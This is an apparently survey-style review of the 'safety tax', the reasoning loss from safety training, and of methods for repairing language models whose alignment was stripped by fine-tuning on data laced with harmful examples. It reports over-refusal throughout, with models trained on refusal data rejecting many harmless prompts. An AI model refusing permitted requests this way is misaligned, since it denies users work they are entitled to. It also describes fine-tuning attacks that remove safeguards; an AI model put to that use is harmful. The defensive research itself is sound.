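The other two models lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. The DeepSeek model fell from 55.6% to 40.4% and LIMO from 49.5% to 34.9%, while their harmful scores fell from 50.7% to 6.3% and from 29.5% to 1.2%. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only one point of accuracy, but its harmful score was still 42.1%. LIMO lost 8.1 points of accuracy with SafeChain, and its harmful score rose slightly, to 30.5%. LIMO therefore got worse at reasoning without becoming safer, which doesn't fit the idea of a fixed trade-off between reasoning and safety.

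The SafeChain paper reported that training on its dataset could improve reasoning on some tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the line of Python text in the coding tests distorted that result, since it also made reasoning models skip their thinking. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only supervised fine-tuning, whereas DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Their models also date from early 2025, so their results are better evidence that a safety tax exists than of its size today.

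### Rewriting the safety data

The DeepSeek model's small loss with SafeChain gave Tiansheng Huang, lead author on *Safety Tax*, and his co-authors the idea that unfamiliar text might cause the tax. A larger DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the text probably resembled what the smaller model would have written itself. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*.

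In their method, distribution-grounded refinement, the model that needs repair rewrites each safety example in its own words, with the reasoning and the answer rewritten separately. A filter rejects any rewrite that exceeds 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or comments on the instructions instead of following them, and restores the original text. Training then proceeds as usual.

Xie and her co-authors tried this on s1.1-7B with three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each. The reasoning in STAR-1 is based on written safety policies, and R1-ACT has the model follow fixed steps to assess whether a request is harmful. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests, gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests on three safety tests, and had a harmful score of 55.1% on BeaverTails.

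| Safety data | Reasoning (%) | Safe answers (%) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

Rewriting the DirectRefusal data cut the reasoning loss it caused from 39.3 points to 9.1, while the share of safe answers fell by only 3.2 points. This is good evidence that much of the loss comes from the form of the data and not from safety itself. The original versions of STAR-1 and R1-ACT also support this, because they produced equal shares of safe answers but reasoning scores almost 20 points apart. It's less clear which feature of the text matters. A reasoning model's rewrite of a fixed one-sentence thought is probably longer and more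 varied as well as more familiar, and any of those changes might help.

Reasoning accuracy still fell in every case, by between 9.1 points with DirectRefusal and 15.5 with R1-ACT. On the larger s1.1-32B, average reasoning accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data. However, the rewritten data gave weaker protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On WildJailbreak, a test made of such prompts, 82.0% of answers were safe with the rewritten data, compared with 91.6% with the original.

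The reasoning scores also call for some caution, because Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering together, which may have cut off long answers. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 57.4%. Some of the measured losses may therefore depend on how much a model writes.

To test the explanation further, Xie and her co-authors compared answers to mathematics problems before and after safety training. As they increased the amount of original DirectRefusal data from 100 to 600 examples, the new answers resembled the old ones less and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from 0% to 100%, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include a run on 600 original examples, but the two accuracies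 differ by more than 12 points, so individual scores are probably noisy. The similarity measures can't establish cause either, because a model that can no longer solve a problem will also write a different answer.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) extends this idea by having the model write its own safety examples from the start, using an instruction that steers it towards refusing, so no larger model has to supply the reasoning. It reports favourable trade-offs between safety and reasoning on Qwen3 and the distilled DeepSeek models.

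### How much safety data to use

If the loss grows with the amount of safety data, a provider should use as little as possible. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, were among the first to measure how little is enough. They used LoRA to fine-tune Meta's original LLaMA 7B, which had no safety training, on 20,000 Alpaca instructions mixed with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the mixture, were enough to reduce it substantially.

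General ability hardly changed. The table shows three multiple-choice tests and AlpacaEval, which measures how often ChatGPT preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Safety examples added | BoolQ (%) | OpenBookQA (%) | PIQA (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 500 | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 77.2 | 35.2 | 79.3 | 30.8 |
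| 2,000 | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

Over-refusal instead increased with the amount of safety data. Bianchi and colleagues tested the models on 50 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". The model with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious answers to more than half of them. None of the four scores in the table shows this increase. A provider following their results would use between 500 and 1,000 safety examples and test harmless requests separately.

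Differences in training and testing may explain why 2,000 safety examples did no harm here when 600 badly damaged s1.1-7B's performance in mathematics. Even the largest mixture used to train LLaMA had ten ordinary instructions for every safety example, so the model was still being trained to give helpful answers. The models in *Safety Tax* were trained only on refusals. LLaMA was also trained through a small LoRA add-on, and tests such as BoolQ don't require a long chain of reasoning that a change of style could disrupt. A provider that still has the customer's data can copy this mixture when it repairs a model, but someone who has only the finished weights would need to find substitute data.

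For recent reasoning models, even 500 safety examples may be more than necessary. Xie and her co-authors fine-tuned s1.1-7B on just ten examples from each of their datasets. The average share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to 89.3% with DirectRefusal, 98.2% with STAR-1 and 88.4% with R1-ACT. They conclude that the model already has the knowledge to identify harmful requests and that training only activates it. If smaller datasets cause a smaller loss in reasoning performance, as their experiments with 100 to 600 examples suggest, most of that loss may be avoidable.

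Using fewer examples doesn't prevent over-refusal, however. The model trained on all 959 R1-ACT examples answered 81.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while the one trained on ten answered only 43.8%. The full dataset includes harmless requests that the model assesses and then answers. In the small sample, all ten requests were harmful and every assessment ended in refusal, so the model trained on them refused far too often. Adding more refusals wouldn't have helped without harmless requests in the data.

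### The choice of training method

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and his co-authors compared six ways of damaging and repairing the same models. Four used supervised fine-tuning: LoRA; QLoRA, which compresses the frozen weights to save memory; AdaLoRA, which gives larger add-ons to the matrices that matter most; and IA3, which only learns to scale some of the model's internal signals. The other two, DPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), used preference training. ORPO trains the model to imitate the good answer and to make it more likely than the bad one, and it needs no frozen copy of the model.

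Each model was first damaged with 390 harmful questions and answers. General ability in the table is the average score on MMLU, GSM8K, BoolQ and PIQA. The harmful score is based on a majority vote of three judge models on 1,900 questions.

| Damaged with | Llama 3.1, harmful score (%) | Llama 3.1, general ability (%) | Gemma 2, harmful score (%) | Gemma 2, general ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
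| Nothing | 35.1 | 76.4 | 2.2 | 77.6 |
| LoRA | 73.6 | 67.7 | 8.9 | 74.6 |
| QLoRA | 68.2 | 68.8 | 11.0 | 77.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 76.0 | 77.5 | 2.4 | 76.3 |
| IA3 | 52.0 | 77.5 | 2.1 | 76.8 |
| DPO | 41.5 | 76.2 | 22.6 | 79.8 |
| ORPO | 75.8 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 76.3 |

Zhang and colleagues then repaired every damaged version of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with each of the six methods, using 950 examples from the public preference dataset safe-rlhf. On Llama 3.1, DPO generally restored the most safety, though it did less well on models damaged with LoRA or QLoRA. It also reduced general ability more than any other method. Gemma 2's general ability stayed stable whichever method they used, so the effect of a repair on general ability can depend on the model. They couldn't explain the difference, because the models' developers haven't published their safety data.

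Most methods restored less safety with 500 examples from hh-rlhf, an older preference dataset, than they had with safe-rlhf. With hh-rlhf, DPO again restored the most safety on Llama 3.1, with the same exceptions. Repairs with LoRA, QLoRA and DPO all caused large losses of general ability. In one case, a LoRA repair lowered general ability from 77.5% to 55.8%. The IA3 attack had left that model's general ability intact and given it a harmful score of 52.0%, compared with about 75% after stronger attacks. IA3 repairs had almost no effect on general ability.

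Some repairs made models less safe. This happened occasionally with versions of Llama 3.1 that IA3 or DPO had damaged only slightly. It also happened when the researchers used LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO to repair versions of Gemma 2 that had resisted the original attack. This is probably because the preferred answer in a preference dataset only has to be less harmful than the rejected one. Gemma 2 had a harmful score of 2.2% to begin with, so training it on such answers could make it less safe. This is another reason to test every model first and repair only those that fail.

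Damage and repair don't cancel each other out either. Zhang and his co-authors damaged and repaired Llama 3.1's safety over five rounds, using ORPO each time, and its general ability declined modestly. The attacks became less effective with each round, but so did the repairs. With hh-rlhf, the first repair lowered the harmful score from 74% to 63%, but in later rounds the score settled at about 77% whatever they did. The most effective repair reused the questions and answers from the attack, with the good and bad answers swapped. Even then, the model drifted over successive rounds. For a customer who sends new data every few months, starting each job from the original aligned model would be safer than repeatedly repairing the last one.

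### Repairing with LoRA alone

If changing too many weights causes the tax, a smaller change should reduce it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman repaired three distilled DeepSeek models, with 7B, 8B and 14B parameters, using the DirectRefusal data that had been so damaging in *Safety Tax*. They used full fine-tuning in one set of runs and LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible rank, in the other. They applied LoRA only to the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

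As before, full fine-tuning made the models much safer but clearly worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe while keeping their mathematics, science and coding scores close to the original. The 14B model scored slightly lower on coding and the 8B model slightly lower on AIME, while the 7B model improved a little. Raising the LoRA rank did not improve the balance between safety and reasoning. In the 14B model, applying LoRA to only the middle 16 of the 48 layers worked nearly as well as applying it to all of them.

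This is a strong reply to *Safety Tax* because it uses the same dataset and changes only the training method. But the safety tests contain only harmful requests, so they can't show whether LoRA also prevents over-refusal. The benefit also disappeared when the researchers tested instruction following in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training. They argue that reasoning is spread across many directions in the weights and can survive the loss of one, while simpler skills depend on fewer directions and so are easier to damage. If they're right, LoRA may offer the least protection for narrow tasks like an insurer's.

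LoRA also has to change the model enough to make it safe. In experiments by Xie and her co-authors, a QLoRA repair with the original DirectRefusal data left reasoning at 58.0%, but scores on all three safety tests were unchanged, so the training had apparently done almost nothing. With the same settings and rewritten data, 98.7% of answers were safe and reasoning averaged 59.2%, slightly above the starting point of 57.8%. That is the best result in their paper, and it came from both improving the data and limiting the update.

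Different learning rates may explain why LoRA does no damage in one study and a lot in another. Xie and her co-authors used 0.00001, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 0.00005. Zhang and his co-authors used 0.0002, and their LoRA repair lowered Llama 3.1's score by more than 20 points. The models, data and ranks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A provider can't assume that LoRA will protect a skill without testing the settings on its own model.

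### The tax in late 2026

The most recent attempt to remove the tax uses reinforcement learning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, first define it precisely. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards, then

change = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

The change is performance after safety training minus performance before it, so a loss is negative. The tax is the size of any loss, and it is zero if performance stays the same or improves.

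SAVeR² begins with brief supervised fine-tuning on 100 harmful prompts. In the reinforcement learning that follows, another language model scores each answer on whether the reasoning identifies the harmful intent, the whole response is free of harmful content, the reasoning and the answer agree, and the answer offers useful advice. The training also includes mathematics, coding and general questions, and it removes the part of each safety update that would impair reasoning.

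The table gives the tax on the average score from five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, and its safety column averages eight scores. The models are distilled DeepSeek models of three sizes. STAR-1 here means supervised fine-tuning on the STAR-1 dataset. TARS and Alpha-Align are reinforcement learning methods for safety. PPO and GRPO are general reinforcement learning methods, which Sun and his co-authors ran with a single reward for safe answers.

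| Method | Safety, 7B (%) | General ability, 7B (%) | Tax, 1.5B (points) | Tax, 7B (points) | Tax, 14B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 44.0 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
| SFT | 49.7 | 63.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| STAR-1 | 82.8 | 61.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| TARS | 73.0 | 63.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Alpha-Align | 67.8 | 60.0 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| PPO | 83.5 | 62.1 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 78.7 | 61.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
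| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Every tax in the table is below 10 points and most are below 4, far below DirectRefusal's 30.9 points in 2025. Methods that gave more safety didn't consistently have a higher tax. At 7B, Alpha-Align had the highest tax and gave less safety than any other method except SFT, while SAVeR² had the lowest tax and gave the most safety. SAVeR²'s designers ran the comparison, so the ranking may be biased in its favor, but the tax doesn't rise steadily with safety among the other methods either.

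Part of the improvement since 2025 probably comes from differences in the models and benchmarks used. Training on STAR-1 lowered the performance of s1.1-7B by 17.1 points in the experiments by Xie and her co-authors, but lowered that of the 7B DeepSeek model here by only 4.0. A drop in performance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model and benchmarks were used.

An average can also hide a loss on a single test. SAVeR² has no tax at 14B by this measure because gains on other tests offset a drop in the model's MMLU score from 67.7% to 64.6%. At 7B, the average fell by only 0.7 points, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, which would matter to a customer who bought the model for programming.

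Over-refusal was harder to remove than the loss of reasoning. Without harmless requests in its training data, SAVeR² produced a model that refused 47.7% of harmless prompts on average, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Adding harmless requests lowered the refusal rate to 22.3%, but also lowered the average share of safe answers on two tests from 99.0% to 96.1%.

Sun and colleagues also applied their method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Afterward, the model's reasoning correctly identified the risk in 73.0% of responses, up from 38.0%, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The training took 500 steps on 1,024 Ascend processors. A developer might accept that much computation to repair a flagship model once, but a fine-tuning service couldn't repeat the training for every customer.

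## The case that editing weights erases what fine-tuning taught

A weight edit avoids most of the computation that retraining requires, and some edits take only seconds. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which reviews recent work before proposing its own edit, finds that most methods now act after fine-tuning and that many avoid further training for practical reasons. The objection is that an edit can remove the skill the model learned from the customer's fine-tuning along with the harmful behavior.

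If W is the aligned model's weights and Δ is the change that fine-tuning made, the tuned model is W + Δ. The change Δ contains both the damage to safety and everything the model learned from the customer's data. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned five aligned models to turn plain questions into SQL, the language of database queries. All five scored 0% beforehand and about 80% afterwards. Removing all of Δ would make these models as safe as they were at the start, but their score would go back to 0%. An edit therefore has to remove only the harmful part of Δ.

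*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) orders edits by how much of the model they change, from every weight down to single neurons and small circuits. A narrower edit leaves more of Δ unchanged but depends more on finding the right weights, and researchers disagree about whether safety has a distinct location in the weights.

### Adding a safety vector

RESTA, from Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, is the simplest edit. It adds a fixed list of numbers, the safety vector, to the weights of the tuned model:

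repaired weights = W + Δ + γ(W − U)

Here U is an unsafe copy of the aligned model, so W − U points from unsafe to safe, and γ sets how far to move in that direction. Bhardwaj and his co-authors made U by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. If they had used Meta's pre-trained model as U, the difference would have contained helpfulness as well as safety. They set γ to 0.5 throughout.

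After LoRA fine-tuning on five ordinary datasets, RESTA lowered the average harmfulness score from 33.6% to 13.2% on the researchers' own set of 550 questions. After full fine-tuning, it lowered the score from 22.2% to 4.7%. The table shows task performance in the LoRA runs.

| Test | Aligned model (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After RESTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese reasoning (XCOPA) | 61.4 | 65.0 | 64.2 |
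| Hindi inference (XNLI) | 35.6 | 41.5 | 40.6 |
| English reasoning (COPA) | 87.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 11.6 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.7 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average loss of 2.41% relative to the tuned model's score. A customer might prefer to compare the loss with what fine-tuning had added. Fine-tuning gained 20.4 points over the five tests, and RESTA removed 3.9 of them, or about a fifth of the gain. But the differences are small enough for chance to matter, and the drop in programming amounts to only two problems.

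The vector can do damage because it changes every weight in the same way regardless of the task. *LSSF* (2026), which proposes a trimmed version, argues that safety vectors also contain components that suppress general ability. Any part of the vector that points against Δ cancels some of the skill, and a larger γ cancels more.

But a model can lose much of Δ and still perform its task. RESTA has an optional first step called DARE, which sets a random 30% of the entries in Δ to zero and divides the rest by 0.7 to keep the average change the same. The scores stayed roughly the same too. Earlier research that Bhardwaj and colleagues cite removed more than 90% of the entries this way with little loss. The amount of Δ an edit removes is therefore a poor guide to how much skill the model loses. Skill seems to depend on whether the remainder still points in about the same direction.

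### Projecting the update

RESTA leaves Δ in place and adds to it. In the grouping that *TRACE* (2026) uses, the other main family of edits masks or projects Δ itself. Safe LoRA, from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, is the best-known example. For each layer it takes V, the aligned model's weights minus those of its unaligned version (by default the pre-trained model), and replaces the fine-tuning update:

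Δ becomes CΔ, where C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Multiplying Δ by C keeps the part of Δ that lies in directions alignment also changed and discards the rest. Safe LoRA does this only in layers where the cosine similarity between Δ and CΔ (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is below a threshold.

A layer with just two weights shows what can go wrong. Suppose alignment moved them by V = (3, 4), and fine-tuning an insurer's claims classifier then moved them by Δ = (4, −2). The projection of Δ onto V is

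(Δ·V / V·V) V = (4/25)(3, 4) = (0.48, 0.64)

The similarity between (4, −2) and (0.48, 0.64) is 0.18, so a threshold of 0.35 would trigger the edit. The edit corrects the second weight, which fine-tuning had moved against alignment. But if the classifier works because the first weight moved by 4, that change is now only 0.48, or 12% of what is required. The length of the whole update has shrunk from 4.47 to 0.80. The calculation used no information about insurance claims, so it could not selectively preserve what fine-tuning had taught the model about them.

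By the same arithmetic, if fine-tuning had moved the weights by (−3, −4), exactly reversing alignment, the projection would leave that update untouched and the similarity would be 1. Projection keeps any movement along the alignment direction, whether towards alignment or away from it. Some of Safe LoRA's benefit may therefore come simply from shrinking the update Δ, which pulls the model back towards the aligned one and would also weaken any skill stored in Δ.

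In practice, Hsu and his co-authors use a faster formula, VVᵀ divided by the size of V, which takes about 9 milliseconds per layer instead of 2.2 seconds. It shrinks directions rather than removing them, and it shrinks the ones that alignment changed least the most. They also project few layers. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, a threshold of 0.35 selected seven layers of the LoRA add-on, about 11%. The attack success rate fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell only slightly, from 50.7% to 49.8%. Before fine-tuning, the summary score was 34%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35% of its layers projected, and they found that projecting more layers tends to hurt task performance.

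Other groups had worse results. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues) tested Safe LoRA on Llama-3-8B with a threshold of 0.6. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 27.2% on GSM8K's mathematics problems and from 88.8% to 75.7% on sorting news stories by topic, while the harmful scores improved by only about eight points on both tasks. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Safe LoRA on three aligned models. It barely changed average accuracy (54.7% before, 54.8% after), but the average harmful score rose from 43.5% to 44.5%.

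So the same method can halve a skill or leave it unchanged. The threshold probably explains much of the difference, and a provider would have to tune it for each model and perhaps for each task, testing both task performance and safety.

### Resetting selected weights

Yang and his co-authors edit individual weights, which should spare more of Δ than projecting whole layers. They run 256 harmful prompts through the aligned and the tuned model and average the internal representations at a layer two-thirds of the way up. The gradient g then shows how changing each weight would bring the tuned model's average closer to the aligned model's. A weight becomes a candidate for resetting if

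g × (tuned value − aligned value) > 0

which means that a small step in the helpful direction would move it towards its old value. The method resets the 0.2% of candidates with the largest gradients, recomputes everything, and repeats this for 20 rounds by default. It can't reset more than about 4% of the weights.

Resetting a weight removes its entire share of Δ, and the method chooses which weights to reset using only harmful prompts. If task performance falls by more than 5% in the first five rounds, the method restarts with an extra step that returns 20% of the newly reset weights to their tuned values. It chooses these weights by their effect on harmless prompts. Yang and colleagues call this step rollback, but later papers and the rest of this section use the name for the whole method.

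Across 125 tuned models, covering five models, five tasks and five levels of contamination, rollback cut the average harmful score from 33.25% to 1.74% and lowered task performance by 2.93%. These results are much better than RESTA's or Safe LoRA's, but they depend on measuring task performance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a provider repairing an untrusted customer's model may have no reliable test data. Such a provider most needs the repair but is least able to measure how much task performance it removes. When test data is missing, Yang and colleagues assume that performance hasn't dropped, which turns off the method's protection of the customer's skill.

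### Deleting weights

*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) was motivated by a problem with in-training defences, which try to keep the model close to its aligned state. Lisa, for example, alternates between safety data and the customer's data. A high learning rate or many passes through the data will pull the model away from that state anyway, and customers often need those settings to teach the model their task. The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B with 5,000 examples, of which 20% were harmful and the rest came from GSM8K.

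| Passes through the data | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, plain fine-tuning (%) | 76.5 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 77.8 | 78.7 |
| Harmful score, Lisa (%) | 55.4 | 54.8 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Harmful score, Antidote (%) | 61.5 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 65.3 | 63.6 |
| Accuracy, plain fine-tuning (%) | 21.0 | 25.8 | 26.5 | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| Accuracy, Lisa (%) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 24.4 |
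| Accuracy, Antidote (%) | 13.6 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 16.1 | 13.9 |

Lisa protected the model only while it had learned almost no mathematics. Between five and ten training passes, the model's accuracy rose to 21.7% and most of the protection disappeared. Raising the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.001 had the same effect, increasing the harmful score from 52.3% to 77.3% and accuracy from 4.0% to 24.7%. This is good evidence for the complaint, at least with so much harmful data.

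Antidote waits until fine-tuning is over. It runs harmful examples through the model and scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signal that reaches it:

score of weight j = average over harmful examples of |wⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

Xⱼ is the input to that weight. Antidote then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. Zeroing a weight is more drastic than resetting it, because it removes the effects of pre-training and alignment on that weight as well as those of fine-tuning.

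Its harmful score does stay fairly level however long the fine-tuning lasts, as the researchers hoped. But Antidote took between 5.8 and 10.7 points of accuracy from the plain model, and after 40 passes it had destroyed over two-fifths of the model's score in mathematics. On film reviews, an easier task, the loss was small until the edit became large:

| Weights deleted | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
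|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score (%) | 79.4 | 73.6 | 68.7 | 64.6 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| Accuracy (%) | 95.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.4 | 91.1 | 80.1 |

Going from 15% to 25% lowered accuracy by 11 points and raised safety by less than two points. Even then, judges flagged more than half of the model's answers.

Antidote may do damage because the weights it deletes aren't specifically harmful. A weight that matters for describing a burglary probably matters for writing English sentences in general. Huang and colleagues tested this by choosing the weights with harmless examples instead. The average harmful score was 68.5%, hardly worse than the 67.4% they got with harmful examples. This suggests that the score used to choose weights does little to separate harm from the model's other abilities.

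### Replacing neurons

NLSR (short for neuron-level safety realignment) puts something in the place of what it removes. Yi and her co-authors first exaggerate the effect of safety training to make a reference model:

reference = (1 + β) × preference-trained weights − β × supervised weights

Both sets of weights come from aligning the same model, once with a preference method such as DPO and once with supervised fine-tuning only. With β at 0.9, the reference model refuses nearly every harmful request. To find the parts of each layer that contribute most to safe answers, the method makes a simplified, low-rank copy of the layer that gives nearly the same output on safety examples, and marks the largest 20% of the entries in that copy. It then compares the marked entries in the tuned model with those in the reference, and replaces them in layers where the two differ. It chooses these layers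 partly at random, weighted by how much they differ.

Each replacement overwrites a piece of Δ, so NLSR could erase a skill just as a reset can, but in the published tests it mostly didn't. In the comparison where Safe LoRA cut GSM8K accuracy to 27.2%, NLSR raised it from 51.0% to 55.6% and lowered the harmful score from 53.2% to 15.4%. On news topics, NLSR lowered accuracy by one point and the harmful score from 55.7% to 19.7%. These results are evidence against a general rule that editing weights erases skills.

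The choice of neurons explains only part of this success. On film reviews, replacing randomly chosen neurons lowered the harmful score from 56.6% to 46.1% and slightly raised accuracy, while replacing the neurons Yi and colleagues selected lowered the harmful score to 20.4%. The result also depends on how the provider aligned the reference model. With supervised fine-tuning alone, NLSR got the harmful score no lower than 46.6%, and accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.9% to 93.6%.

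### Adding noise

Panacea first tested adding random numbers to every weight of a fine-tuned model, an edit that contains no information about safety. The model's harmful score fell further as the noise grew stronger, but so did its accuracy on GSM8K, which dropped to 0.7% at the strongest setting.

This simple experiment supports the case against weight edits better than most of the elaborate ones. Random noise doesn't target harmful behavior, so if it makes a model safer, it presumably does so by damaging whatever fine-tuning taught, including the ability to write a usable answer to a dangerous question. A falling harmful score is therefore weak evidence of a successful repair unless the model also keeps its task performance.

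Panacea replaces the random noise with a perturbation ε that it works out during fine-tuning. If g(w) is the error on the customer's data and h(w) the error on a set of harmful examples, training solves

maximise over w and ε: λ[h(w + ε) − h(w)] − g(w), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

The last term makes the model learn the task. The bracket rewards weights from which one small push would make harmful answers much less likely. The limit ρ keeps the push small, and λ sets how much it counts. For given weights, the best push has a simple form:

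ε = ρ ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

Panacea computes ε, a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the error on harmful examples fastest. When fine-tuning ends, it adds the latest ε to the weights.

Each step needs three gradients, where plain fine-tuning needs one. The first is the gradient of g on the customer's examples. The second is the gradient of h on harmful examples, which gives ε. The third is the gradient of h at w + ε, which can't start until the second is finished. Each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, which is why Panacea took by far the most computing time of the defences that Tan and colleagues timed.

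In the main experiment, with Llama-2-7B and 10% harmful data mixed into GSM8K, plain fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 45.8% and accuracy of 16.2%. Panacea gave 20.1% and 16.7%. Without Panacea's final weight perturbation, ε, the figures were 44.3% and 16.0%, so ε accounted for nearly all of the safety gain and did not reduce accuracy. A perturbation aimed at harmful answers clearly preserves more of what fine-tuning taught than random noise does.

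Panacea does reduce accuracy in some cases. Accuracy on news topics fell from 83.5% to 81.1%, and Llama-2-7b-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 20.0% to 17.2%. But Gemma-2-9B-it gained 3.3 points while its harmful score dropped from 54.4% to 15.6%. Wang and colleagues also tried a λ ten times as large on Llama-2-7B. The harmful score fell to 5.3%, close to what a provider would want, but accuracy fell to 8.7%, about half of what plain fine-tuning achieved. At the default setting, Panacea preserves the skill partly by leaving one answer in five harmful.

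### When the prompt format changes

In July 2026, Guo, Ma and colleagues reported much larger losses in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*. They suspected that existing repairs work well only if the person doing the repair uses the same prompt format as the person who did the damage. A prompt format is the fixed text around a user's message, such as the system prompt and the markers that show who is speaking. They used a nearly empty format, each model's normal chat format, and a custom format that an attacker might invent.

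The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it on three tasks: writing SQL queries, summarising dialogues, and turning English instructions into shell commands. They mixed 1,500 harmful examples from BeaverTails into each task and measured the attack success rate on 700 other harmful prompts. They then repaired the models with RESTA, rollback, Soft-SFT, SSRD and their own method, ROPD. Soft-SFT retrains the model with extra weight on the first few words of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect. SSRD uses training to correct the model's internal representations of harmful requests.

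The table gives Llama-2's results on SQL. Before repair, the tuned models scored between 0.603 and 0.611, where 1 means every query matched the reference exactly, and their attack success rates were between 61.9% and 65.0%. Each cell shows the SQL score and then the attack success rate in per cent, both measured in the format used for the repair.

| Format of damage / repair | RESTA | Rollback | SSRD | Soft-SFT | ROPD |
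|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain / plain | 0.583 / 21.9 | 0.587 / 37.7 | 0.582 / 28.4 | 0.220 / 50.1 | 0.607 / 20.1 |
| Plain / chat | 0.374 / 2.3 | 0.570 / 8.4 | 0.239 / 2.1 | 0.369 / 5.9 | 0.596 / 2.1 |
| Chat / plain | 0.036 / 53.1 | 0.411 / 28.9 | 0.481 / 46.3 | 0.000 / 49.9 | 0.566 / 28.3 |
| Chat / chat | 0.600 / 6.3 | 0.588 / 30.9 | 0.582 / 3.1 | 0.358 / 6.3 | 0.626 / 2.4 |
| Custom / plain | 0.078 / 66.9 | 0.191 / 19.4 | 0.099 / 40.6 | 0.245 / 49.6 | 0.489 / 19.3 |
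| Custom / chat | 0.575 / 47.6 | 0.572 / 84.0 | 0.590 / 3.3 | 0.372 / 5.1 | 0.612 / 2.3 |

After RESTA, the model's task score was 0.583 when the damage and the repair both used the plain format. When the damage used the chat format and the repair used the plain one, the score fell to 0.036. The model had lost almost all of its skill at the task, yet it still answered 53.1% of the harmful prompts. In one mismatched case, rollback made the model more dangerous, with an attack success rate of 84.0%.

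Guo and colleagues attribute this to how RESTA and rollback decide what to change. Both estimate what safety looks like from the model's behaviour in one format. If the model learned the harm in a different format, the estimate is wrong, and the edit changes weights that have little to do with the problem.

Some of the fall to 0.036 may come from the change of format in the test. A model that learned SQL in the chat format has to write it in the plain format, which might be harder even without a repair, and the comparison has no score for an unrepaired model tested this way. In the reverse case, where such a score is available, the edit caused nearly all of the loss. A model that learned SQL in the plain format scored 0.600 in the chat format before repair and 0.374 after RESTA.

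For the other models, matching formats helps a great deal but does not guarantee that the fine-tuned score survives. With the chat format on both sides, RESTA lowered Qwen's score only from 0.696 to 0.694 and Gemma's from 0.693 to 0.686, and it reduced their attack success rates to 14.9% and 5.6%. But with the plain format on both sides, Gemma's score fell from 0.683 to 0.353.

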